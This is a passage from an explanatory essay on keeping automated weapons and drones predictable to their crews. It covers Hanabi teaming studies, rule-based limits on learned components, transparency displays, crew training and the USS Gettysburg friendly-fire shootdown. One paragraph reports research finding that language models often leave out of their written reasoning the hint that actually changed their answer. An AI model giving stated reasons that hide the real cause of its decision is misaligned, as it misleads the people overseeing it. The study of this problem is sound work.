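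Players were split on the eighth question, which asked about mental workload. Their comments indicated that the learned agent often took little effort because they had given up on working with it. After it failed to act on several hints, one player said, "I don't know what the point is." Low workload can therefore be a sign that a supervisor has stopped trying to work with the system.

Novices rated the learned agent and SmartBot similarly after their games, and dislike of the learned agent was concentrated among experienced players. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unfamiliar style of play prevents. Three players did well with the learned agent, reaching 24 points, but all three still gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, a news account of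 the study, describes the results as more uniform than they were, saying that people "consistently hated" playing with the learned agent.

A later, larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), had 241 people play four games with each of two agents, drawn from a pool of eight that included one moving at random. Players then rated each agent's teamwork on a scale up to 35. Excluding the random agent, the correlation between a team's score and this rating was only 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The variety of an agent's actions predicted the rating somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.30.

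Obvious mistakes seemed to hurt ratings badly. The researchers calculate that an agent's rating would be 9 points lower if it discarded cards it knew to be playable one percentage point more often. This goes beyond their data, because in the tests that supplied the figures, no agent except the random one made this mistake in more than about half a percent of its moves.

The 2025 results also weaken the case for choosing a rule-based partner on principle. SmartBot and the Other-Play agent received comparable teamwork ratings this time, and some of the highest ratings went to agents trained by another method, off-belief learning. This method starts with an agent that acts only on what the game reveals and reads no hidden meaning into its partner's moves. Each later version learns to play with the one before. People can evidently work well with a learned policy, and training that leaves less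 room for arbitrary codes may help.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) bases a questionnaire on Klein and colleagues' theory of joint activity. In one study, 94 students played two games with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent called Rainbow. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the person's cooperativity at 4.1, the rule-based agent's at 3.7 and the learned agent's at 2.4. On the item closest to predictability, the person and the rule-based agent both averaged 3.7 and the learned agent 2.3.

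This was a hard test for the learned agent because it had trained only with the rule-based agent, and the researchers expected it to do poorly with any other partner. Before students rated a partner, the researchers also told them whether it had been human or artificial. That could have affected the comparison between human and artificial partners, but it is less likely to explain the gap between the two agents.

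### What a card game can show about combat

Hanabi has no enemy, and a mistake loses only points. Players may not explain their moves, whereas a crew can talk and designers can give a machine displays of its planned actions. The people in these experiments played only a few games with each agent and were not taught how it plays, but a military crew would have a manual and months of practice. Scores in the 2021 study rose from the first set of games to the second, so people can adapt even without instruction. The learned agents used methods published by 2022, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

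A high score with a familiar partner does not guarantee a high score with a stranger. This is the finding that carries over best, and it follows from the arithmetic of the signalling example as well as from the games. The size of the loss and the preference ratings carry over much less well. Siu and colleagues warn that the value players placed on varied actions might not hold in tasks where people want a repetitive and predictable teammate, and air defence may well be one of them.

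Preference is also different from performance. The players in the 2021 study preferred SmartBot but did not score significantly better with it. A crew's dislike of a machine still matters if it leads them to stop using it or stop checking what it does.

### The case for learned behaviour

Written rules handle the situations their writers anticipated. A rule can be simple but wrong, as when Patriot's broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile also matched a British Tornado. Designers can add exceptions, but the list may soon become too long for a crew to rehearse. A learned policy might do better by responding to combinations of speed, height and manoeuvre that nobody listed, if those combinations resemble cases from its training.

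Results from Hanabi give this argument mixed support. In the 2019 comparison, the best learned agent averaged 23.92 points in the two-player game, against 22.99 for SmartBot, a hand-written program. Hand-written programs did better with three, four and five players. In the five-player game, the best of them averaged 24.89 points, against 16.80 for the best learned agent. Many of the learned agents also failed when paired with an unfamiliar partner, which is itself an unforeseen situation. A reviewer can check written rules for missing cases, but usually has to test a learned policy to find its weak points.

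Written rules can also be hard for people to follow. The program that won the five-player comparison uses a mathematical code to pack information about several hands into each hint. Bard and colleagues say this kind of strategy is impractical for people because of the bookkeeping it requires.

The other argument for learned behaviour is that an enemy can exploit a predictable system. An enemy who discovered that the invented Aegis rule allows firing only on tracks faster than 250 metres per second could send a missile at 240, or send enough decoys that met every condition to make the ship run short of interceptors.

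Game theory gives this argument some support. Bard and colleagues note that in a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can find a strategy that guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, because the value of a strategy depends critically on what the partners do. Hu and colleagues observe that the "inhuman" strategies produced by self-play may help against an opponent but are less useful with a partner. An air-defence battery has both an opponent and partners, so a strategy that works against the opponent can still make it harder for the team to work together.

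### Predictable to the crew but not to the enemy

An enemy can still learn to predict a system whose behaviour was learned. A policy that never changes and includes no randomness will respond the same way whenever its inputs are the same. An enemy who observes enough engagements or captures a working system could study it for longer than the crew trained with it. In the worst case, the enemy could predict what the system will do when its own crew could not.

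A machine's behaviour has to depend on something the crew knows and the enemy doesn't if it is to be predictable only to its own side. Suppose a battery can cover one of two valleys each night. If it always covers the northern one, an enemy who knows this can always get through by the southern one. If the system chooses at random each evening and the result stays secret, the enemy gets through only half the time on average, even if he knows how it chooses. The crew sees the result and can send friendly aircraft through the uncovered valley every night.

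But everyone who needs the result has to receive it. A friendly pilot who missed the message would fly into the covered valley half the time, and every additional unit or ally that received it would give the enemy another chance to intercept it. The enemy might also detect the battery's radar and work out which valley it was covering.

Designers can reduce this problem by separating what the crew needs to know from what would help the enemy most. A crew needs to know whether the machine may fire, at what kinds of target, in which area, and how to stop it. It would help an enemy to know which launcher will fire or in what order the system will attack its targets, but these can often vary without confusing the crew. Some information is valuable to both sides, such as the location of a safe corridor, which friendly pilots must know but an enemy could also fly along.

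The Hanabi experiments had no opponent, so they cannot establish how well this would work. A convincing test would need an opposing team that could study the system over many engagements and change its tactics.

### A learned component inside fixed limits

In an intermediate design, a learned component proposes an action and a separate program checks it against fixed rules that determine which actions are allowed. If the action passes, the system carries it out or waits for approval, depending on the operating mode. If it fails, the system falls back on a preset action, such as holding fire and alerting the operator. The limits on time and area in Directive 3000.09 are rules of this general kind.

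Siu and colleagues suggested in 2021 that "logic filters" could stop learned Hanabi agents from making obvious mistakes, though they did not test the idea. In their 2025 study, players could press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable, which gives a rough indication of what such filters might achieve. In 43 percent of the presses that followed an agent's play, the information available to the agent showed that the card was unplayable. In 13 percent of those that followed a discard, it showed that the card was playable. A simple filter could have blocked all these easily defined mistakes, but they were only a minority of the moves that puzzled or annoyed the players.

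The table shows one possible division for an air-defence battery. It is an illustration, not an established standard.

| Function | What the crew must be able to predict | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to fire and response to a stop order | The exact action | Fixed rule |
| Area and times of engagement | The exact boundary | Fixed rule |
| Order of fire against several confirmed missiles | That every target is within the limits, and roughly how long the sequence will take | Learned component inside limits |
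| Classification of tracks | How often it is wrong, and in what conditions | Learned component, with a fixed fallback for doubtful tracks |

The SOP can then state the limits and the fallback completely, and describe the learned behaviour only in as much detail as the crew needs for planning. A newcomer would need to know that the system will not engage anything outside its assigned area, but not which of six missiles it will engage first.

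A limit can fail if the information it uses is wrong. In 2003, a rule allowing fire only at ballistic missiles would not have saved the F-18, because Patriot had classified a false track as a ballistic missile. Some limits should therefore use information that does not come from the component they are meant to restrain, such as the time, the launcher's position or the number of missiles already fired. These limits have drawbacks too. A cap on the number of missiles fired would reduce the harm from a faulty classifier, but it could also stop the battery from firing in the middle of a real raid.

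The crew also needs to know when a limit has blocked an action. If the system doesn't fire, the learned component may have found no target, or it may have selected one that the limits ruled out. In the second case, the operator may still have time to check the track and ask for authority to engage it, but only if the system shows that it has blocked a shot.

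## Making the machine show what it will do next

A machine can block a shot or take other actions without the crew noticing. Tank crew members use calls to tell each other which step comes next, but an automated system makes no such calls unless its designers add them. The main proposals for adding them fit different steps of the procedures that crews already use.

| Proposal | What the crew sees or hears | When | Step it serves |
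|---|---|---|---|
| Plays | A completed plan for a named task, or a report that the machine can't do it | Before the action | Order and read-back |
| Transparency display | The machine's current action, its reasons and the expected result | While a decision is pending | Recommendation, then approval or veto |
| Legible movement | A path that reveals the destination early | During the action | Monitoring |
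| Competence report | How well the machine does this task in these conditions | During planning, and when conditions change | Report of readiness |
| Notice of changed control | A warning that the machine now responds differently, with its new limits | After damage or modification | Report of a fault |

### Calling a play

A commander can predict a machine more easily by ordering something the two have rehearsed. Christopher Miller, who designs ways for people to direct automation, and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman developed this idea as Playbook, named after a sports team's book of set moves. Each play's name stands for a goal and a limited range of ways to reach it. In American football, a "Hail Mary" sends players far downfield for a long pass. They can run many routes, but a running play would not count as a Hail Mary even if it gained plenty of ground, as Miller points out in *Trust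 and Delegation* (2014).

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning missions by uncrewed combat aircraft. The commander first chose one of three missions, such as "Airfield Denial". The software's model of Airfield Denial already included a flight in, an attack and a flight out, with an optional attack on air defences. The commander had to add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The commander could also make further choices, such as whether the aircraft flew in formation, before pressing "Finish Plan" to leave the rest to a planning program. A plan for several aircraft took as few as five selections.

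If the target was too far for the aircraft's fuel, the planner reported that it could not produce a workable plan. Miller requires the machine to comply or report that it can't, whether the commander sets a goal, a plan, something to include or something to avoid. This serves as a read-back, because the commander sees either the finished plan or the report of failure before any aircraft takes off.

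Once the mission starts, Miller wants reports to focus on departures from the plan. His model is an anaesthetist who supervises several colleagues, reviewing their plans at the start and hearing periodic updates, but letting a significant deviation interrupt other work. A pilot with four drones could treat silence as a sign that the play was on course, but the SOP would need to fix a time for each drone to check in, because a failed radio also produces silence.

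Plays also rest on unstated assumptions, which Miller calls the "backplane". For example, drones commonly return to a set point if they lose the control signal, or issue an alert at "bingo" fuel, the level at which they must head home. He recommends warning the pilot before a play starts if it will bring fuel down to that level. An SOP should list such defaults beside each play, since a newcomer who knew only the play's name would be surprised when a drone turned back.

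The evidence for plays is encouraging but mostly concerns workload. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites experiments in which calling plays reduced operators' workload, even in conditions the plays were not designed for. Users also found plays easy to understand. But people who give only broad orders may follow events less closely and be slower to notice that they need to intervene. According to the same report, developers had not yet combined plays with deep learning, the method behind many learned policies.

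Recent flight tests use similar orders. In February 2026 an F-22 pilot told an MQ-20 drone to fly patrols, move waypoints and take on simulated threats, according to AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22 for Mock Combat* (2026). In September the US Navy gave an MQ-20 a complete plan of what to do and when, as Ceder (2026) reports in *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*. In October an F-22 pilot used high-level commands to direct a YFQ-44A, one of the Air Force's new uncrewed wingmen. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force disclosed neither the manoeuvres nor details of the software, so outsiders cannot tell whether the commands had fixed limits, as plays do, or whether the pilot could foresee how the drone would carry them out.

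Procedures for these aircraft are still at an early stage. After a pilot in a parked F-35 commanded an MQ-20 from a tablet in a test, the Air Force planned further work on tactics, techniques and procedures, according to Airforce Technology's *Autonodyne’s Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo*. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force* reports that an executive at General Atomics, which makes the MQ-20, admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is really hard.

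Some developers are moving away from fixed plays. According to Oxford (2026) in *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program*, Collins Aerospace says its Sidekick software, which has flown another of the new wingmen, adapts to each pilot's working style. This might suit a pilot who always flies with the same drone. But if the adaptation changes how the drone responds to an order, a replacement pilot could give the same order and get a different result.

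How much to delegate may depend on the stage of the decision. *Designing by Degree*, a study of uncrewed naval vessels, asked experts to compare three patterns: delegating tasks throughout, delegating goals throughout, and varying the level of automation by stage. The experts judged the mixed pattern the most realistic. For a battery, this could mean letting the machine decide how to search but using a tightly defined play for firing.

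### Displays of actions, reasons and outcomes

In 2014, Jessie Chen, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, and her colleagues proposed situation awareness-based agent transparency, a three-level model for deciding what a machine should display. Level 1 covers the machine's goal and current action, and level 2 covers its reasons. According to Military Embedded Systems, level 3 adds the expected results, the likelihood of success and any uncertainty. A planner for uncrewed boats might show that it intends to send boat 2 to a harbour entrance (level 1) because boat 2 is the nearest with a working camera (level 2), and that the boat should arrive in 12 minutes unless the current strengthens (level 3).

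*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known test. Participants acted as an operator sending several kinds of uncrewed vehicle on missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first and a second plan. Every participant used three versions of the display. The second version added the agent's reasons, and the third also added its projections and uncertainty.

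In three of every eight missions the agent's first choice was wrong, because it did not account for information available to the participant, such as the commander's intent. The experiment could therefore measure correct reliance, meaning how often people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. Participants did better with more transparent displays, and their trust and usability ratings also rose. Neither workload nor response time increased, although earlier research had found that transparency increased both.

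Related experiments had more mixed results. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which transparency improved performance without necessarily raising workload. Trust rose as the displays became more transparent but stopped rising when they included uncertainty. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), showing uncertainty seemed to make an interface less usable, even though operators performed better and relied more on its key parts. Designers who consider only users' ratings might therefore remove information that helps users perform better.

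Extra explanation can also do harm. Julia Wright and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory tested an agent that suggested route changes for a simulated convoy. Participants were less likely to accept bad suggestions when the agent explained its suggestions, but this benefit shrank when it added further detail about the information behind each one.

The evidence is limited. DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, counted only five studies that had varied the level of transparency and measured outcomes such as performance, workload and trust. Some of the results also come from the same project, as several of these experiments used IMPACT, a multi-vehicle planner. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) found better team performance and better-calibrated trust with two interfaces, one for IMPACT and the other for an infantry robot.

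Newer work has not closed the gap between the laboratory and the field. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) still lists explainability among the main challenges and cites a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, most of them done in laboratories. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, F-16 and F-15E pilots directed uncrewed XQ-58A aircraft in a simulated air battle. According to Aerospace America, the main aim was to study the pilots' workload and awareness, and the team produced recommendations on how to display the drones' intent and status. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that the flight reduced workload, but designers need figures for pilots using different displays before they can apply that finding.

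### A recommendation as a verbal report

A display for planning missions can hold a paragraph of reasons, but an air-defence crew may need the same information in a few words. Suppose that a battery's software recommends firing at a track, and that the last useful moment to launch is 30 seconds away. The following text is invented:

"The system recommends engaging track 41. The classification model has labelled it a cruise missile with a score of 0.93, based mainly on its altitude of 60 metres, its speed of 250 metres per second and its heading towards the defended area. The object has not answered identification requests, and only one radar is tracking it. The predicted probability of a successful intercept is 0.85 if launcher 2 fires within 30 seconds."

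At a normal speaking rate of 150 words a minute, reading this aloud would take the whole 30 seconds. Most of it could fit in a standard report lasting about eight seconds.

| Element | Spoken report | What the crew can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "Track four-one, cruise missile." | Find the track on the screen |
| Basis | "Low, fast, inbound. No reply. One radar." | Ask another battery whether it sees the object |
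| Confidence | "Probable." | Decide how much checking is necessary |
| Intended action | "Firing launcher two" | Check that the launcher and target are correct |
| Time left to veto | "in twenty seconds unless vetoed." | Decide whether there is time for the check |

The time must run from the end of the report, because the crew can't use the seconds they spend listening. The last two elements also depend on the operating mode. The wording above suits supervisory control, but with a person in the loop it would have to be something like "Launcher two ready. Approve within twenty seconds."

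"One radar" may be the most useful phrase in the report because it prompts the crew to check the track with an independent sensor. Such a prompt might have exposed the false track that led to the loss of the F-18 in 2003. "No reply" is weaker evidence, since a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either.

The word the system displays for its confidence needs a fixed numerical meaning. For example, "probable" could mean that the system is right at least nine times in ten when it displays that word. A classifier's score alone usually can't provide this meaning, because how often an alarm is right depends on the share of aircraft that are hostile, as the earlier arithmetic on alarms showed. Testers would have to check the word against results from both heavy raids and quiet days.

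Machines can already produce some standard reports. In an August 2025 exercise, fighter pilots asked Raft AI's Starsage software to assess the threat, and it replied with a "picture call", the format human air battle managers use to describe groups of enemy aircraft. It reported a single group of five. Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test* describes the exercise, partly from the company's own account. The software used a simulated sensor feed, and a human battle manager monitored it. The exercise showed that software can use a format pilots know, but it did not test whether the pilots could catch a wrong report.

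### Movement that reveals its goal

Crews also predict one another by watching. The roboticists Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa showed in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013) that predictable motion and legible motion can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out early. Someone reaching for one of two cups might predictably move straight towards it, whereas a legible reach would swing out to that cup's side, away from the other one.

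The theory assumes that observers expect efficient movement, so a goal seems less likely the more the path so far would be a detour on the way to it. If both goals were equally likely at the start, then

P(goal | path so far) ∝ e^(−detour)

where the detour is the distance already covered, plus the shortest remaining distance to the goal, minus the shortest distance from the start.

For example, suppose a drone is heading for one of two patrol points, each 20 km away and 8 km apart. If it flies straight towards the left-hand point, then after 5 km it has made no detour for that point and a detour of only 0.5 km for the other. With detours measured in kilometres, an observer would give the left-hand point a probability of 63 percent. If the drone instead starts 37 degrees left of the centre line, the detours after 5 km are 0.6 km and 2.1 km, and the probability rises to 81 percent. The drone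 makes its goal clearer by flying about 600 metres further.

In the 2013 experiment, people watched videos of movements towards one of two objects and stopped the video once they felt sure of the goal. Overall, they inferred the goal sooner from the legible movements, while the predictable ones better matched what they expected when they knew the goal in advance. Dragan and Srinivasa later found that too much exaggeration made observers doubt that the robot was going to either object.

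A crew that has called a play already knows the goal, so predictable motion should suit it better, and any departure from the expected path would then be a sign of trouble. Legible motion would be more useful to people who did not hear the order, such as infantry near a robot or the pilot of another aircraft, but an enemy with radar could also infer the goal from the path. These experiments involved short movements at close range, and no one has shown that a pilot could infer a drone's goal equally well from a symbol on a screen.

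### Reports of competence and changed control

The Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aimed to develop machines that continuously assess their own performance and report it to their human partners (DARPA, 2019). This would be a fuller report of readiness than a tank loader's "up", covering what the system had learned, under what conditions, and where its strategies applied. Crews could use the report to choose a machine for a task and decide how closely to supervise it.

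In an example published by I-Connect007, CAML's manager, Jiangying Zhou, describes a choice between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. The first can tell a person from an object with 90 percent accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The second is 99 percent accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times. Zhou leaves the decision to the passenger, but the second car is the better choice despite its shorter record, provided that both faced similar conditions. If it was right in 98 of 99 trials, its true accuracy is probably between about 94.5 percent and almost 100. If the first car was right in 900 of 1,000, the range is about 88 to 92 percent.

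A machine that made no errors in 20 trials could plausibly still fail one time in seven, so competence reports should always include the number of trials. Recognising unfamiliar conditions is a harder problem, because a record from rainy nights is weak evidence of how the machine will perform on a smoky one. DARPA lists CAML as complete, but the programme's public summary gives no results.

Some of this information could also go into a manual. An article in War on the Rocks proposes an "agent manual" for supervising autonomous aircraft. It would express risk as a probability based on how hard a task is for the machine, and would take account of how much attention the operator can spare. Crews can study a manual in advance, but it can't show them changes as they happen, such as a sensor icing over.

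DARPA's Learning Introspective Control (LINC) programme began with the problem that damage or a field modification can make a vehicle's control law wrong. The control law is the rule that converts the operator's inputs and the sensor readings into commands to the motors. A LINC system compares the vehicle's behaviour with a learned model of that behaviour. If the difference threatens stability or control, the system switches to an updated control law and must tell the operator.

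DARPA's *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* (2021), an invitation for companies to bid, says the display should show the operator which actions are still safe, for example that turning the steering wheel 90 degrees will produce a controllable turn. It should also show continuously how accurate the system's picture of the situation is, because the system needs time to learn after a major change, and until it has, both the old and new limits may be unreliable. A crew's report might be "Control changed, still learning", followed by "New limits, half wheel to the left". An ordinary fault report wouldn't be enough, because the steering still works but the same movement of the wheel now has a different effect.

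In a 2024 test, high winds damaged a robot's treads on an obstacle course, and the robot turned its body to catch the wind like a sail and finished the climb. DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024) calls the new behaviours "pleasant surprises" for the research teams. Without notice, though, an operator who saw an armed vehicle turn sideways for no apparent reason might well stop it.

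In late 2025 a team including Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, tested its LINC controller on a 1.5-metre uncrewed boat that had to hold its position beside a larger one despite wind and thruster failures.

| Control | Time in the safe zone | Reduction in recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 63% | (baseline) |
| AI helps the operator steer | 82% | 34% |
| Operator sets speed and position, AI steers | 94% | 61% |

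The figure of 34 percent comes from Unmanned Systems Technology and the rest from Aurora, which does not give the number of runs. The boat performed best when the operator did the least steering. These figures measure control of the boat, so they don't show whether its operators understood what had changed or could have taken over safely.

### Limits of explanations

An explanation can make people trust a machine more without helping them recognise its mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and people were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

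Mercado and colleagues got a better result, possibly because their participants had information that the agent lacked and could compare it with the agent's reasons. An explanation that the crew can't check mainly persuades them to trust the agent. Evaluators should therefore include wrong recommendations in every test and count how many the crew rejects, because higher trust ratings alone could mean that the crew is trusting the agent even when it is wrong.

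A second difficulty is that explanations take time and attention. The National Academies point out that greater transparency helps only once a person is attending to the system. A supervisor watching other screens needs an alert first. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adds that displays meant to explain AI make the interface more complex, which can weaken the human control they are supposed to support.

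Designers can move most of the explanation out of the engagement. Crews can study the system's plays and limits beforehand, hear a short report during the action, and examine the reasons for its behaviour afterwards. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is working with the Air Force on ARCADE, an AI tool for debriefing missions with drone wingmen. Debriefing can prevent later mistakes, but it can't help a crew that has 20 seconds to stop one during an engagement.

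The most serious objection is that a stated reason may not be the real cause of the behaviour. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave language models questions with hints about the answer, then looked at cases in which a model had changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. Any system that produces its explanation separately from its decision could have the same fault, though newer models may do better and a missile classifier works differently from a language model.

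Engineers can test a stated reason in simulation. If the system attributes its recommendation to a track's low altitude, they can raise the altitude, keep everything else the same, and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, altitude may have had no influence, or the speed and heading alone may have been enough to produce the recommendation. The engineers therefore also have to change the inputs in combination.

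Fixed rules make this much easier. When a checking program blocks a shot because the target is outside the assigned area, the rule it applied is the actual reason for the block. A learned classifier's explanation of its output may not give the actual reason. The basis in the verbal report above therefore consists of measurements the crew can verify, such as the object's height and the number of radars tracking it. The crew can use these to check the target even if the classifier called it a missile for other reasons.

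## Training crews with the machine and with each other

A crew can check a track's height, or ask how many radars are detecting it, only if its members have practised doing so in the few seconds available. A written procedure lists the words to use and the switches to turn, but crews need training to learn what the screen looks like when the machine is wrong and to prepare to challenge a classification when a missile may be on its way. Training also has to involve the other units that the machine's decisions affect, because a battery or a cruiser can shoot down pilots its crew has never worked with.

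### How the Army trained Patriot crews

Hawley was as critical of how the Army prepared Patriot's crews as he was of the system's automatic mode. After the 1991 Gulf War, he writes, the Army staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training. He thinks a more automated system often demands more expertise, not less as many people assume, because operators can't intervene well unless they understand how the algorithms reach their decisions.

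Before 2003, training concentrated on getting crews certified to join their unit's operational rotation. Instructors judged operators by whether they carried out the procedures correctly, so success in rote drills became the working measure of readiness. The Army's routine personnel practices then moved operators on before they had become proficient. As a hypothetical example, if operators arrive at evenly spaced times, stay for two years and need 18 months to become proficient, only a quarter of them will be proficient on any given day. Short training and rapid turnover therefore do more harm together than either would alone.

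Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". In automatic mode, the crew's job is to recognise the system's mistakes and stop them. If the crew can't recognise them, the system's decisions always stand. Semi-automatic mode is little better if the operator approves every recommendation, since the battery then fires at the same targets a few seconds later. Hawley's claim is slightly too strong, because even a poorly trained crew can obey a cease-fire order from outside, although the safeguard is then the person giving the order rather than the crew.

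Hawley also doubts that training can solve the whole problem. He writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system, because people are very poor at staying vigilant when nothing happens for long periods. Better training should help crews catch more errors, but designers shouldn't treat the last operator as a dependable safeguard. This is an experienced observer's judgement from 2017, and he gives no figures comparing crews with different training.

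### Where drills fail

In a drill, a crew practises responding to a cue until it responds quickly and in the same way every time. This is why a tank loader can change battalions without relearning the calls. However, the drill does not test whether the cue is correct. If a crew practises engaging every track that the screen labels as a ballistic missile, and performs each step perfectly on a false track, a checklist of steps would record no mistake.

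Hawley describes operators trained this way as brittle in the same way as Patriot's algorithms. A supervisor is useful only if he can handle cases that the machine can't. Suppose the machine misclassifies two tracks in 100. A crew that catches nine in ten of these errors reduces the rate to two in 1,000. But a crew that has rehearsed only the ordinary cases, which the machine also handles well, may catch none of them.

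Exercises that look realistic can still train crews poorly. Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, quotes a Patriot platoon leader who complained that training battles had too much happening at once, "so all it trains you to do is just react". The officer said combat was more complicated. An exercise full of hostile missiles rewards speed and gives crews no practice in noticing the one track that isn't hostile.

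### Training on tough cases

Hawley recommends hands-on training with "tough cases" that stretch operators' skill and their understanding of the system. Crews should learn from experience when they can trust the machine and when they need to look more closely. The Army moved in this direction after 2003, adding incidents like the two shootdowns to its courses and teaching trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject a classification. Hawley considered most of these changes additions to an old curriculum, and the courses had not become much longer.

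A known incident can also become another drill, because trainees who expect the "Tornado scenario" will spot it without learning to question anything else. Instructors can reduce this risk by changing one fact at a time, as in the invented examples below. In each example, the screen shows a low, fast track that has not answered an identification request.

| What else the crew can find out | What is really there | Good response |
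|---|---|---|
| Three radars hold it and no friendly aircraft is due | A cruise missile | Engage at once |
| Only one radar holds it | Interference | Ask another battery, and hold fire while time allows |
| It is on the route of returning aircraft | A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder | Ask the air controller who is still out |
| No aircraft has answered for ten minutes | A friendly aircraft, while the ship's own identification equipment is broken | Report the fault and stop treating silence as a sign of hostility |

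The set includes the first case because crews who trained only on machine errors would learn to hesitate. Hawley warns that a mass missile attack could overwhelm operators who supervise too closely. Instructors therefore have to record missed missiles as well as wrongful shots, and how long each decision took.

Training crews on hard cases seems to conflict with the purpose of an SOP, since crews who think for themselves may become harder for others to predict. A unit can avoid much of this conflict by standardising the questions crews ask and leaving the answers open. For example, every crew could ask "Who else holds it?", "Who is still out?" and "Is identification working?" in that order. A newcomer would then know which question came next, and a neighbouring battery would have its answer ready.

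Simulators make such training affordable, but Hawley sees a serious weakness in them: people need to intervene mostly in extreme situations, which are the hardest to reproduce. Instructors can rehearse only the failures they have thought of. Hawley also cites no trial in which crews trained on tough cases handled a new situation better than drilled crews did, so the support for the method comes from his reasoning and from accidents.

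### The USS *Gettysburg*

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The cruiser was the air-defence commander for the strike group around the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*, which had come to fight the Houthi movement in Yemen. The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the causes as too little integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (the duty to challenge a superior's mistake firmly), and a lack of cohesion across the group.

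The cruiser and the carrier had little practice together. The Navy had planned a ten-day group exercise at sea but cut it to two days because the East Coast was short of refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Air Force Times reports that a strike group official told investigators the crews had simply moved down a list, with no chance to find out that something didn't work and try another way. The two ships were apart for nearly 60 percent of their time under way during the deployment. The cruiser operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the incident.

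The cruiser's Link 16 and identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, both used to recognise friendly aircraft, had been failing for weeks. Link 16 is a radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. IFF equipment sends a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Shukla, drawing on the Navy's report, writes that the watch officer's log recorded an average of 11 IFF faults a day in the final week. There were five more failures in the last five hours, and nobody reported them up the chain of command.

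#### The night of the shootdown

The carrier's aircraft were to attack Houthi targets that evening. Members of the air wing could not recall anyone representing the cruiser's air-defence commander at the briefing. The cruiser's crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the ranges at which fighters and ships would hand over targets. As a result, members of the watch did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

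Link 16 failed on the cruiser at about 18:15 GMT, two minutes before the strike aircraft took off, and stayed down for around three hours. The Houthis responded with missiles and drones sooner than the crew had expected, so commanders sent some of the strike aircraft to help defend the ships. This surprised the cruiser's captain, who called his superiors to express concern. While the last aircraft were still returning, observers on the cruiser believed that every aircraft had landed.

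A new watch had meanwhile taken over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. Its members didn't know the IFF was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025). The crew had also reduced the coverage of the main radar while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

At 23:23 the watch detected two tracks approaching. They were Super Hornets coming in to land, but they appeared as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The captain decided to fire in self-defence, and the ship launched its first missile about a minute after detecting the tracks. The pilot and weapons officer of the leading aircraft saw the launch and assumed the target was a drone. They ejected when the missile turned towards them, and rescuers later picked them up.

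The cruiser fired again about 40 seconds after the first shot. The second crew used their afterburners and watched the missile pass one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the group had taken for a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain had the authority to overrule the cruiser but gave no order to hold or cease fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. By then both missiles had long since finished their flights. An earlier order might have stopped the second shot, and a five-minute delay could easily have led to the loss of the third aircraft too.

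#### What the crew inferred from silence

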